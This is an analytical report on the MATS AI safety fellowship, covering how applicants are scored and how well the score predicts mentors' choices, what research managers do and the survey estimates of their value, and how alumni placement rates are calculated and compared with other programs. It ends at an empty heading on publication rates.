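A hypothetical applicant has grades, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.8 for research, 0.6 for machine-learning engineering, 0.9 for software, 0.5 for mathematics and 0.7 for soft skills. The execution score is 0.67, the sum of 0.30 from machine-learning engineering, 0.27 from software and 0.10 from mathematics. Execution adds 0.23 to the composite score, and soft skills add about 0.11. Only the research part of the composite changes with relevance.

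| Match with the chosen streams | Research part | Composite |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Adjacent | 0.50 × 0.68 = 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Distant | 0.50 × 0.48 = 0.24 | 0.58 |

On MATS's own scale of 0 to 4, these scores would be 2.96, 2.72 and 2.32. The average person who reached the streams on the empirical track scored about 2.46, so the same applicant would be well above that average with direct experience and below it with distant experience. To match the score that direct experience gives, the applicant with distant experience would need perfect grades in machine learning, software, mathematics and soft skills.

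The multiplier measures fit with the chosen streams, not how conventional an applicant's ideas are. Someone who has spent years on an unpopular method gets the full 1.0 when applying to a stream that uses it, while a well-published researcher in a fashionable area gets 0.60 when applying to a stream on something else. The multiplier does make it harder to change fields, and many of the people an entry program exists to serve are doing that. It can also reward unusual experience only if a mentor works on the same subject, so unconventional applicants depend on which mentors MATS has picked.

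MATS needed the multiplier in the second stage, but applicants made their final choice of streams in the third, so MATS must have relied on some earlier indication of interest. The working document recommends making early stream choices optional because they add more friction than value. If applicants made those choices hastily, some lost points for a careless answer.

### Whether the weights matter

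MATS chose the weights in its composite score by judgment. MATS's *A3 — Are the composite weights right?* estimated which weights would best predict whether at least one stream ranked an applicant, using 480 people with complete grades, 65 of whom had been ranked. The best-fitting weights were 0.57 for research skills and 0.23 for mathematics, more than three times the actual mathematics weight of 0.07. The weight for machine-learning engineering fell from 0.175 to zero, and the weight for soft skills fell from 0.15 to 0.05.

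The fitted weights predicted the streams' choices slightly better than MATS's actual weights, but the difference was well within the uncertainty of a sample this size. Giving all five grades equal weight did just as well as MATS's choice. This is common when people who are strong in one area tend to be strong in others, because most sensible formulas then rank them in a similar order. For an applicant, the exact percentages matter less than the grades themselves and the relevance multiplier, which can move one person far up or down the ranking. The analysts tried other values for the multiplier and found almost no improvement. This means that mentors also prefer people with closely related experience, but it isn't evidence that such people do better research.

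Machine-learning engineering may have received no weight because it overlaps with the software and mathematics grades, or because streams cared about it less than MATS expected. Preferences also varied by stream. Mathematics and research skills counted most in interpretability. Streams on oversight and control, which study how to supervise AI systems that people cannot fully trust, favored software skills and soft skills. In streams that test what models can do, applicants with higher soft-skills grades fared slightly worse. A single composite score is a compromise between these preferences, and the working document suggests showing mentors a separate score for their own type of stream.

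### How well the score predicts mentors' choices

The analysts used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a score sorts applicants. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom at least one stream ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.0.

MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that the composite predicts stream rankings with an AUC of 0.82 across all 1,683 applicants on the empirical track, and 0.68 among the 791 who went on to apply to streams. The higher figure overstates the score's accuracy because a low composite kept most people from reaching a stream, where mentors could have ranked them. The screen's own rejections therefore count as correct predictions.

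The lower figure avoids this circularity but is biased in the other direction. The screen had already removed most of the weak applicants, so those left were more alike, and any measure ranks similar people less well than very different ones. Statisticians call this restriction of range. The composite would probably do better than 0.68 on an unfiltered pool of applications. However, the working document recommends putting a second score next to the composite, which implies that at least some mentors saw the composite while ranking. If so, part of the 0.68 comes from the composite's influence on their rankings.

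The next table divides the 1,683 applicants into five equal groups by composite score.

| Composite score | Share who reached the streams | Share ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 16% | 0.9% |
| Second fifth | 30% | 2.7% |
| Middle fifth | 31% | 3.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 58% | 8.4% |
| Top fifth | almost 100% | 28.7% |

According to MATS's own table, about a quarter of applicants in the bottom three groups, some 260 people, reached the streams, although its summary says they "essentially never" did. Some had probably also chosen another track, such as theory, where the empirical composite did not determine who advanced. MATS also let through 14 people with strong coding tests despite low composites, and added 118 others, apparently to fill out some streams' lists.

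These exceptions are rare evidence of what a strict cutoff would miss. Streams ranked about 22 of those 260 people, and those 22 were 15% of everyone they ranked on the empirical track. The working document still recommends a hard floor that would exclude the lowest 30% to 40% of finalists, on the grounds that streams hardly ever rank them. The 260 make up a third of the finalists, so such a floor would have removed all 22. Some of the 22 may have been theorists or policy researchers, whom the empirical score was never meant to judge, but the loss is still larger than the recommendation implies.

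Few applicants advanced through the special routes, but those who did fared well. Streams ranked 5 of the 14 people who advanced on their coding tests, compared with none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced in the normal way. Another 14 had failed the central review but had trained with a mentor who used a separate process. Streams ranked 57% of them, although mostly through that same mentor. Samples of 14 are too small to settle much, but both results suggest that screening on a single score misses people whom a second source of information would identify.

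### Tests beyond the composite

MATS's *A2 — Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tested whether other information MATS had collected could improve on the composite, adding one item at a time and measuring how much better the combination predicted the streams' choices. The coding test raised the AUC by 0.01, and a measure of how applicants prioritized different AI risks raised it by 0.03. A count of previous AI safety activities added nothing. The largest gain, 0.05, came from the first part of a test of research taste, meaning judgment about which research is worth doing, but even that gain could be due to chance.

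In the research-taste test, applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. About half of the empirical-track finalists took it, because each stream decided whether to ask for it. According to MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, streams ranked 47% of those whose answers exceeded expectations and 12% of those whose answers fell below. The test predicted the streams' choices about as well as the composite score did for the same people, but the two scores were only weakly correlated, so each probably measures something the other doesn't.

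Of the 393 people who took the test, MATS caught 24 misusing AI tools and may have missed others. The 24 had an average score of 64, equal to that of the best honest group, but streams ranked only three of them. A written test that a language model can pass therefore needs supervision or reliable detection of AI misuse.

Streams in the summer's megastream used a take-home test designed by Anthropic. The composite did not predict how well applicants did on it, but only 87 took it, and they had already passed a strict selection. The estimate is uncertain enough that a modest relationship is still possible.

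### The coding test and later performance

The results so far measure agreement between the score and the mentors. To assess how well the people they picked turned out, MATS has the ratings that mentors gave their fellows. The table shows three cohorts before summer 2026, with figures from MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* and *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*.

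| | Cohort 7.0 | Cohort 8.0 | Cohort 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the coding test for admission | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Correlation of the coding test with mentors' ratings | −0.11 | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Share of variation in ratings explained by application features | 8% | 34% | 26% |

The coding test predicted admission well but did not predict which fellows would do well. By a rough calculation, the correlation between fellows' test scores and their ratings across the three cohorts is about −0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.14 either way. Correlations run from −1 to +1, where +1 means that test scores and ratings put fellows in the same order and 0 means that test scores don't help predict ratings. Any positive relationship among fellows is therefore very weak at best.

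The working document concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because the ratings cover only people who were admitted. Most fellows had good coding scores, which leaves little variation to compare. Those admitted despite a poor score must have had other strengths, such as an outstanding research record, which would raise their ratings and hide any benefit of programming skill. Even if the test doesn't help in choosing among strong candidates, it could still identify applicants who cannot program. The 14 people who got through on their coding tests alone are slight evidence for keeping it. The case for dropping it is stronger when it is used to rank applicants near the top, because the ratings do apply to that group and show no benefit.

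The last row of the table uses R², the share of the variation in fellows' ratings that a formula can account for. MATS summarizes its results as under 25%, although two of the three figures are higher. All three are probably too high, because a formula with many inputs and few people will match some of the variation by luck. The later two cohorts had nine inputs and about 60 fellows each, so even inputs unrelated to the ratings would be expected to explain roughly 15%. After the standard correction for this, the three figures fall to about zero, 23% and 12%. At least among those admitted, then, most of the difference between highly and poorly rated fellows was not visible in the application. Some of it may not have existed yet, since a fellow's success also depends on the project and on getting along with the mentor.

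MATS has less evidence for its language-model grading than for human review. MATS's *C5 — Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* tested a simplified version of the model's grading on old applications from cohorts 8.0 and 9.0. The model sorted each applicant's skills into familiar, applied and expert, and the number in each group explained about 5% of the variation in mentors' ratings, roughly what chance would produce. Human reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation explained about 17%. The comparison is unfair to the summer 2026 procedure, because the full rubric turns such evidence into much richer grades and had not been applied to the old cohorts. Still, MATS relied on a model for the second stage without having shown that its grades predict performance as well as people's do.

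MATS's *Part C — Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that, of everything the human reviewers graded, publication record was the most consistent predictor of both mentors' ratings and later publications. It is less helpful for finding beginners, who have few or no publications.

### What the ratings measure

Mentors' ratings are also a questionable measure of success. Mentors grade fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. If these four qualities were unrelated, no single factor could account for much more than a quarter of the variation in the grades. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that one factor accounts for 60% to 69% of it in each of four cohorts, with all four grades contributing about equally. It attributes this to the halo effect, in which a good general impression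 raises every specific grade. Some fellows may really be better at everything, and the ratings cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, the ratings mostly reflect a mentor's overall opinion of a fellow, whom the mentor had usually picked.

Fellows' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, and between a quarter and a third of fellows scored 8 or more. Ratings did not rise in cohort 9.0, the first with a partly centralized review. The working document concludes that better selection alone will not bring dramatic gains, because the applicant pool limits them.

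Flat mentor ratings are weak evidence that the quality of fellows stayed the same, just as rising ratings would have been weak evidence that it improved. Mentors have no fixed standard, so if fellows improve every year, mentors will expect more of them and the average rating will stay near 7. The mentors also change from cohort to cohort. When MATS compiled the figures in May 2026, the summer fellows had not started, so there were no ratings yet for anyone chosen through the central procedure.

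### Judging beginners

This difficulty predates MATS's scores and is not limited to them. In a post written while he worked at the Alignment Research Center, LawrenceC argued that people give up on AI safety too easily after one rejection, because the judgments behind rejections contain so little information. Reviewers often have a short form, a résumé and perhaps a half-hour interview, which show very little about an applicant's research taste, persistence or ability to run a project.

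The most specific evidence in LawrenceC's post is in an appendix and comes from an anonymous senior researcher in the field. This person listed people they had met before 2021 who were then junior or new to the field. For the 60 who already cared about AI safety, the researcher estimated how promising each had seemed at the time and how promising they seemed now, both on a scale of 10. The average scores differed by only 0.05. Individual changes were much larger, with a standard deviation of 1.37, so about a third of the people would have moved by more than that if the changes were normally distributed. Most scores were between 5 and 8, so a change of that size could take someone from the middle of the group to near the top.

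The two people who now seemed most promising to the researcher had seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average" when the researcher first met them. Most of those who had seemed best at first stayed promising or slipped a little.

The researcher reconstructed these first impressions from memory years later, knowing how things had turned out. Hindsight usually makes people remember their early judgments as better than they were, so the first impressions were probably less accurate than the researcher recalls. A single conversation is also a weaker basis for judgment than three stages of forms and tests. The result about the top two carries over best to MATS, because a method can be right on average and still miss the few exceptional people.

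Beth Barnes, who was running the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center by early 2023, told LawrenceC that she nearly had a panic attack over the coding test for a machine-learning bootcamp and probably scored below its usual threshold. When she worked in pairs during the bootcamp, she found that she was not much slower than people with better credentials. LawrenceC collected such cases from people who later succeeded, so they show that a screen can miss good researchers but not how often this happens.

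A fellowship run by Yale's effective altruism group had a similar result with interviews. In the discussion of *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores were not Predictive*, the organizers explained that applicants had already filled in a form, done some background reading and turned up for an interview. Among these applicants, interview scores did not help narrow the field further. The organizers said other groups might still have good reason to be selective. Their finding fits the MATS data, in which the first, coarse cut is easier to defend than the ranking of applicants who pass it.

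If single judgments are this noisy, it matters how many an applicant gets. When each mentor read their own applications, one mentor's mistake did not affect the others' decisions. Under the central procedure, one low composite score can keep an applicant from a hundred mentors, unless a special route brings them back. But the central screen applies the same standard to everyone, saves mentors hundreds of hours, and takes applicants only an hour or two.

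MATS's screen does not shut out everyone with an unusual résumé. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who had no machine-learning experience on their résumé and got into an OpenAI safety stream for autumn 2026. Under the summer formula, someone with no machine-learning engineering loses at most 17.5% of the possible score. MATS's move to three programs a year also gives rejected applicants another chance within months, which makes a mistaken rejection less harmful but does not make the screen more accurate.

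## What research managers do and what they add

A MATS fellow works under a mentor who can spare little time. In winter 2023-24, fellows reported that their mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with them, according to Rocket and colleagues. Nearly all the mentors had said that one more fellow would slow their own projects, and 20% also expected it to take time from their other fellows. In late 2025, people who hire researchers or fund research told MATS that the field was short of senior researchers who could supervise beginners. Research managers take over the parts of supervision that do not require an expert in the fellow's subject.

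Shortage of time was one reason for creating the role. Another was that fellows have an incentive to hide their problems from mentors, who have a say in who continues to the extension and may also advise funders. Rocket, Gil and colleagues also point out in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that a mentor may not be the best person to give career advice or help someone work more productively.

### From confidential coaching to management

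MATS began offering Scholar Support, the coaching service that came before Research Management, with the winter 2022-23 cohort. Coaches did not share what fellows told them with mentors or anyone else who evaluated fellows. Sessions were optional. Of the 60 fellows in summer 2023, 49 booked at least one, and they spent an average of 3.4 hours with a coach over the whole program. Ten fellows used half of the coaching hours.

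Because coaching was confidential, mentors learned nothing from the coaches about how their fellows were doing, and a problem shared by two fellows with the same mentor could go unnoticed if they saw different coaches. In autumn 2023, MATS tried another arrangement with the mentor Ethan Perez. A staff member held mandatory weekly meetings with each of his fellows, asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, how much compute they needed and whether they had feedback for Perez, and condensed the answers into a weekly report. Perez told MATS that these notes gave him almost all the value of his own individual check-ins, and MATS made this arrangement the model for Research Management.

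The change removed some of the protection the coaches had offered. MATS planned to share information only with the fellow's consent, but a fellow may find it awkward to refuse when the meeting is partly meant to inform the mentor. One winter mentor liked having a manager's updates as a check on anything the fellow did not say directly, which is also what a struggling fellow might fear. MATS kept a separate community manager for conflicts and emotional difficulties, and it tries to keep those conversations out of evaluation.

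### A fellow's weeks with a manager

The job centers on a weekly meeting. In *What I like about MATS and research management*, a MATS manager in London writes that the fellow and mentor meet for 30 minutes a week by default and discuss only the research, while the manager helps with everything else, including deadlines, conflicts with colleagues, career plans and sleep. For summer 2026, MATS promised fellows at least an hour with their mentors, so mentor time probably varies between streams.

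The most detailed account of research managers' hours comes from ERA's 2023 fellowship in Cambridge. Räuker and Futerman, who were on its staff, estimated that a manager spent an hour a week meeting each fellow and half an hour preparing. Reading drafts, discussing ideas and talking informally could bring the weekly total to about four and a half hours per fellow. Much of the meeting was spent setting realistic goals for the next week, because fellows tended to underestimate how long tasks would take; one had planned to use software that turned out not to exist.

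Before the fellowship, ERA's managers spent one to three hours with each fellow working out the project's theory of change, the steps by which the research is supposed to reduce a risk. When a project later failed or changed direction, the fellow could go back to this reasoning and find the wrong assumption.

Managers also help fellows decide what to raise in short meetings with mentors, and they pass feedback between the two. One MATS mentor switched from group to individual meetings after a manager passed on what the fellows thought. Another, who was short of time, left the format of a fellow's reports to the manager and commented only on their content. This mentor also heard about small problems early enough to deal with them at the next meeting.

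In winter 2023-24, the managers ran a workshop and office hours to help fellows with their research plans, the first of two graded milestones. Each plan had to name a way AI could cause harm, explain how research could prevent it, and propose a project with specific goals and dates. The second milestone was a ten-minute talk at the closing symposium, which the audience graded.

MATS used the plans' grades to help decide who continued to the extension, and many fellows reused parts of their plans in grant applications. The grades are weak evidence of what the managers added. In summer 2023, when coaching was optional, the averages were 74 for plans and 86 for talks, almost the same as the winter medians of 76 and 86. Fellows' effort also varied, since some mentors that summer told their fellows to put research ahead of the plan.

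In the later weeks, managers comment on paper drafts, help with job and grant applications, and introduce fellows to other researchers. MATS found that managers were more useful in the 2024 extension than in the main program, largely because mentors had stepped back and fellows were working more independently. Only 16 to 18 of the 36 fellows answered its surveys. Some fellows needed very little help, and some junior fellows had never worked with a manager and did not know what to ask for.

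The mentor remains responsible for the science, but managers also comment on it. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) lists feedback on papers as part of the job, and some managers have become coauthors. MATS looks for managers with a specialty in theory, engineering, management or communication. In a MATS recruiting post, the manager Jeffrey Heninger writes that some fellows want help with the details of their research, while others need a schedule or someone to talk to about the strain of the program. Managers differ from mentors mainly in authority, because a fellow can ignore a manager's scientific advice but needs the mentor's approval for a project.

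### A career ladder

In 2024, two full-time managers served the London extension. By March 2026, MATS was hiring senior research managers to lead teams of three or four, with each team supporting 20 to 64 fellows (*Senior Research Manager*, 2026). Senior managers are accountable for their team's feedback from fellows and mentors and for the completion of milestones. These measures show whether people were satisfied and finished on time, but only the mentors' feedback is likely to reflect the quality of the research.

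Other programs have created similar jobs. At the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit in Massachusetts, managers spend 70% of their time on fellows and 30% on running the program, according to a job board's copy of CBAI's *Research Manager, AI Safety*. Managers at GovAI, which researches AI policy, have more fellows each. A manager there works with about 10 of the 20 fellows in Washington, according to *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*, or about 15 of the 45 in Britain, according to *Research Manager (Talent Development Team)*. Less experienced applicants can start as associates. GovAI's British managers also grade applications, interview candidates and pair fellows with supervisors, according to *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*.

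Some posts last only as long as a fellowship. Pivotal Research hired managers on fixed terms for its 2025 winter program. In *Research Manager*, Principles of Intelligence offers a contract for the PIBBSS fellowship in Cape Town. The contract also serves as a trial for a permanent job. In April 2026, *Research Manager, AI Governance* advertised a part-time, fixed-term post working with 8 to 14 fellows. The table gives the pay where advertisements state it.

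| Post | Pay | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, manager, 2026 | $130,000–180,000 a year in Berkeley, £85,000–130,000 in London | permanent staff |
| MATS, senior manager, 2026 | up to $200,000 or £150,000 a year | leads 1 to 4 managers |
| CBAI, manager, 2026 | $100,000–145,000 a year | may be higher at senior level |
| Pivotal, manager, winter 2025 | £42,000 a year if full-time | to March 2025, with an option to extend |
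| PIBBSS, manager, 2026-27 | £6,000 | about three months, cohort of about 24 |

MATS offered £30 to £45 an hour in an earlier advertisement for the London job, or about £62,000 to £94,000 for a full year. The 2026 range is more than a third higher. One likely reason is a shortage of candidates. The careers organization 80,000 Hours spoke to MATS's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, and reports in *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) that research management is a substantial bottleneck. The work requires some familiarity with safety research, and people who have it generally want to do research themselves.

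### What fellows and mentors reported

At the end of the winter 2023-24 program, MATS asked fellows and mentors how much more they had accomplished because of research management, how many productive hours they had gained, and how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as the meetings with research managers. The summer 2023 survey put similar questions to fellows who had used the optional coaching. The table gives medians, with averages in brackets.

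| | Fellows with a coach, summer 2023 | Fellows, winter 2023-24 | Mentors, winter 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accomplished | not reported | 10% (14%) | 10% (12%) |
| Productive hours gained | 8 (22) | 10 (21) | 4 (8.9) |
| Equivalent grant | $750 ($3,705) | $1,000 ($1,711) | $3,000 ($5,900) |
| Average likelihood of recommending it, out of 10 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.7 |

The averages are well above the medians because a few people reported very large benefits. One fellow in summer 2023 valued the coaching at $40,000 and confirmed it was not a typo. Going by the published totals, about 30 people answered the questions on value and hours, and without the $40,000 answer the average value would fall to roughly $2,450. The mentors' figures come from only about 15 answers.

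Fellows recommended management in the winter exactly as strongly as they had recommended coaching in the summer. This may slightly favor management, because the coaching question went only to people who had chosen to see a coach, whereas 92% of the winter respondents had met a manager.

The winter answers are hard to reconcile. Ten hours is 2.5% of ten 40-hour weeks, yet the median fellow also reported getting 10% more done, which would be 40 hours' worth of work. Rocket and colleagues call the two questions functionally similar. Both answers could be right if managers mostly help fellows choose better tasks, since dropping a useless experiment lets someone accomplish more in the same hours. But the fellows could also have been guessing.

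### One extra fellow per manager

Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, makes a simple case for the job in the recruiting post. Fellows estimate that research management helps them get 18% more done on average. If a manager has about six fellows, the gains add up to 6 × 18% = 108%, slightly more than the work of one average fellow. Filan says it is plausible but not obvious that these numbers can be taken at face value.

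For a manager with six fellows, the winter 2023-24 average gain of 14% adds up to 0.84 of a fellow, and the median of 10% adds up to 0.6. The average is the right figure for a total if the highest answers are accurate. If one of the six fellows gained 100% and the other five gained 2% each, the average would be 18%, and nearly all of the manager's benefit would depend on one person's estimate. In a comment on the post, a fellow whom Heninger had managed reported a gain of more than 100%.

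The result also depends on how many fellows each manager has. With GovAI's 10 to 15, the same formula would give two or three extra fellows, but only if each fellow gained as much from a smaller share of the manager's time. That is unlikely, so the result cannot be carried over to programs with larger groups.

A more basic problem is that the surveys had no comparison group of fellows without managers, so respondents had to imagine how they would have done alone, which people do badly. They may also have imagined different alternatives, since without a manager some fellows would have had no help and others would have had more from their mentors. Of the winter mentors, 43% said they would probably or almost certainly have spent the extra time, although all of them thought they could have provided only some of the value. Only 7% of fellows thought their mentor would have done better than the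 manager. Where a mentor would have stepped in, the manager's contribution includes saving the mentor time, which Filan's calculation leaves out.

MATS could test the effect by randomly giving some managers fewer fellows and comparing the results.

Twelve weeks of a Berkeley manager's salary come to between $30,000 and $41,500 at 2026 rates, while a summer 2026 fellow cost up to $27,000 in stipend and compute, before housing. A manager therefore costs at least as much as the extra fellow Filan describes, so on salary alone, hiring one comes close to breaking even at best. However, an extra fellow would need a mentor, while a manager needs none and saves existing mentors a few hours. When mentors are the scarcest resource, this is a better reason to hire managers than the 108% figure.

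### How much science a manager needs

The most common criticism of research managers is that their technical knowledge is limited. When MATS asked winter mentors which skills their managers could develop, 40% suggested more research experience. One experienced fellow who worked alone valued the manager's ideas for the research plan but thought the meetings were otherwise not a great use of time. At ERA, managers sometimes lacked expertise in a fellow's subject, and some fellows cited their managers' lack of seniority as a weakness. Räuker and Futerman replied that more senior people might not have wanted the job.

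80,000 Hours thinks a great research manager often does not need to be a great researcher, and that project managers and executive coaches can do the job very well. In *Advice for budding research managers*, the London manager likewise argues that wanting to help people is the essential quality and that the rest can be learned. The MATS recruiting post sets a higher bar, and its contributors write that being friendly is not enough without some technical background.

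These positions are closer than they seem, because the knowledge a manager needs depends on the mentor. ERA's fellows valued their managers differently depending on how available their mentors were. A fellow with an attentive mentor mostly needs help with planning and motivation. In the extension, when mentors withdraw, the manager may be the only person who looks at the work every week. A manager who cannot follow the work may not notice that an experiment is pointless.

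Managers can also push fellows toward work that fits the schedule. Most extension fellows felt far from publishable results after ten weeks in the main program. MATS responded in part by offering more help with planning projects around conference deadlines and putting more emphasis on work that outsiders can easily evaluate. A reader of the summer 2023 retrospective had already worried that MATS favored projects with clear feedback over speculative ones. Kidd replied that work which often "touches reality" usually has the highest expected value, and that MATS also supported several speculative agendas. Their exchange was about the choice of projects rather than managers, who could push fellows toward either kind. At ERA, some fellows wanted their managers to remind them more often of their original ambitious goals.

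## How placement statistics are made

To calculate a placement rate, a program has to decide who counts as an alumnus, how to find out what alumni are doing, which jobs count and how long after the program to look. Different choices can produce very different rates for the same group of people, and few programs explain the choices they made. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audited 17 programs and found that only two publish the response rate of the survey behind their claims.

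### MATS's 2024 alumni survey

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. It received responses from 72 people, or 46% of those alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in total. Of the respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together, these groups made up 78% of respondents, or 56 people.

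The survey has no data on the other 85 alumni. The table shows how the whole group's rate changes under different assumptions about them.

| Assumption about the 85 who did not answer | Alumni in alignment work | Share of all 157 |
|---|---|---|
| None work in the field | 56 | 36% |
| They are half as likely to as those who answered | 56 + 33 = 89 | 57% |
| They are just as likely to | 56 + 66 = 122 | 78% |
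| All work in the field | 56 + 85 = 141 | 90% |

Rates of 36% and 90% are both implausible. A rate of 36% would mean that every alumnus who ignored the survey had left the field, but busy researchers ignore surveys too. A rate of 90% would mean that everyone who had left answered, while 60% of those who stayed did not. The true rate was probably somewhat below 78%, because people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a form about it and may find the questions awkward. How far below is unknown, and the 57% in the second row is only an illustration. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, has tried to estimate the outcomes of people who didn't answer its own survey, according to a staff comment on Thomas-Walters's audit.

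These limits account only for missing answers. They also depend on the 56 respondents having correctly classified their own work as alignment work. "Conducting alignment research independently" could describe someone with a two-year grant or someone living on savings between job applications. MATS quoted some respondents' descriptions of their current work, including a project at AI Safety Camp and a postdoc on an unrelated subject by someone who thinks about alignment in their spare time, but did not say which category each of these people chose. If only employment and internships count, the rate among respondents falls to 49%, and the possible range for all alumni becomes 22% to 76%.

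One respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems more powerful. MATS had first published 7%, based on five people, but later removed four of them. Two had not finished the program before winter 2023-24, and two had answered only in September 2024, after MATS had compiled its statistics. Counting the two late respondents would have given 4.1%. MATS mentioned them for transparency but argued that including them would be misleading, because it had left out several other alumni who also answered late. The argument is sound, but the three percentages are based on one, three and five people, so they are weak evidence of how common such careers are.

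The result also depends on when a program asks. The survey reached alumni of the first program about two years after they finished, and alumni of the summer 2023 program less than a year after. MATS got less favorable results when it surveyed fellows from its 2024 extension about five months after they finished. According to MATS, 61% of respondents were working full-time on AI safety, and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. The other 17%, three people, had no job or funding. A third of respondents were independent researchers and 22% were doing PhDs. Only half of the 36 fellows answered, so the share of all fellows working full-time on AI safety could have been between 31% and 81%.

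Five months may be too soon to judge, since a job search can take longer. A program that waits two years will find more people in permanent jobs, but also more who have changed careers. For someone deciding whether to leave a job for a fellowship, the early figure is at least as useful, because it shows how likely they are to spend months without an income.

### MATS's later figures

In a recruitment post in January 2026, MATS wrote that approximately 80% of its alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security" and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety organizations or research teams. The post did not give the number of alumni, a survey date or a method. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with Ryan Kidd from the same month, gives the number of alumni as 446, and 80% of that would be about 357 people.

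The 80% does not confirm the 78% from 2024, because the two figures measure different things. The 2024 survey asked about alignment and control, while the newer figure covers safety and security, a wider field that could include policy staff and security engineers. The method may have changed as well. In 2024, MATS said it was looking up where each alumnus had ended up, because this information is usually public. If the newer figure comes from that search, missing answers affect it less. But MATS has not said that it does, and when commenters on the 2026 audit asked for better evidence, Kidd quoted the 2024 report and said that an updated analysis was under way.

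The figure in MATS's call for its January 2027 cohort is 75%. The drop could reflect a harder job market, a larger share of recent alumni still looking for work, or a change in method, and could be partly due to rounding.

A more recent MATS survey appears in the program's May 2026 analysis of its selection process. *Where do MATS alumni go?* covers 106 alumni who answered in the third quarter of 2025. According to its summary, 50% to 80% or more of respondents in each cohort worked at AI safety organizations, but its table gives 83% to 100% per cohort, or about 95% overall. The table also counts most of the same people as working at a "frontier lab", which it doesn't define, so the categories overlap.

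MATS treats these results as an upper limit because alumni chose whether to answer, and the successful ones were more likely to. The rate is also likely to be high because many respondents were probably still fellows, or had only just finished, when they answered. About a third belonged to cohort 8.0, which ran in summer 2025, or to its extension. A fellow on a MATS stipend is doing AI safety research but has not yet been placed anywhere.

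### What other programs publish

Other programs mostly publish their rates where they are trying to attract applicants or money. LASR Labs gives its rate in recruitment posts. Talos Network gives its rate in *Support Talos AI policy placements*, an appeal for donations to a European fellowship in AI governance. BlueDot Impact puts its rate on its home page, and Anthropic includes one in a job posting for its 2026 fellows. BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact* gives a more detailed figure for one course.

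| Program | Rate | What counts | Number of people given | Where published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 2024 | 78% | employed, interning or independent in alignment | 56 of 72 who answered | alumni report |
| MATS, January 2026 | about 80% | working directly in AI safety or security | none | recruitment post |
| LASR Labs | 90% | having "gone on to work in AI safety/security" | none with the figure | recruitment posts |
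| Talos | 70% | roles directly contributing to advanced AI policy and safety | 58 of 83 | donation appeal |
| BlueDot, all courses | 25% | "impactful roles" within six months | none | home page |
| BlueDot, 2022 alignment course | 37% | working about full-time on AI safety | 123 graduates | impact report |
| Anthropic | over 40% | a full-time offer, apparently from Anthropic | none | job posting |

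LASR Labs has the highest rate, 90%, and one of the loosest definitions. It counts anyone who has "gone on to work" in the field, including someone who took a safety job after the program and left six months later. The employers it lists include the British and European governments, OpenAI's dangerous capabilities evaluations team and Coefficient Giving, so it counts grantmaking and regulation as well as research. LASR Labs gave the same rate for its winter 2027 and summer 2026 rounds, and in an earlier post that used Coefficient Giving's old name. The rate may have held steady, especially if LASR rounds to the nearest ten, or nobody may have recalculated it. With 12 to 16 people in a cohort, two or three unsuccessful job searches could change that cohort's rate by more than ten points.

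Talos is the only one of these programs whose advertising gives both the number of successes and the number of alumni, 58 of 83 from 2022 to 2025. The 83 is consistent with an earlier appeal by Talos Network that reported 66 graduates. However, Talos also describes an alumni network of over 100 professionals, and if all of them are former fellows, the success rate would be at most 58%. The 83 may leave out people who finished too recently to judge, which would be reasonable, but Talos does not explain the difference. Talos also spends €20,000 per person to place its top fellows in think tanks and governments for six months. If the 58 include these placements, Talos funded some of the successes it reports.

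BlueDot's home page gives a 25% rate of placement in impactful roles and a total of more than 10,000 alumni. If the rate covered all alumni, more than 2,500 of them would be in such roles, yet the same page puts the number of people working to make AI go well at "only a few thousand". BlueDot graduates may make up a very large part of the field, the 25% may apply to only some alumni, or impactful roles may include work outside AI, since BlueDot also teaches biosecurity.

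The figure for BlueDot's 2022 course is more useful because it includes a baseline. Of that year's graduates, 123 were later working about full-time on AI safety, including 18 who were already doing so when the course began. Excluding those 18, about 32% of the cohort moved into the field. The other programs in the table do not report how many participants already worked in AI safety when admitted, and a fellowship that admits experienced researchers can have a high placement rate regardless of what it teaches them.

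Anthropic's posting gives the share of fellows who received an offer, whereas the company has elsewhere reported that over 35% of past fellows joined it. Some fellows may have turned offers down, and the two figures may cover different cohorts. Anthropic also decides how many fellows to hire, so its rate depends on its hiring budget as well as on how good the fellows are. MATS and LASR can't raise their rates by hiring more of their own fellows.

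### Publication rates

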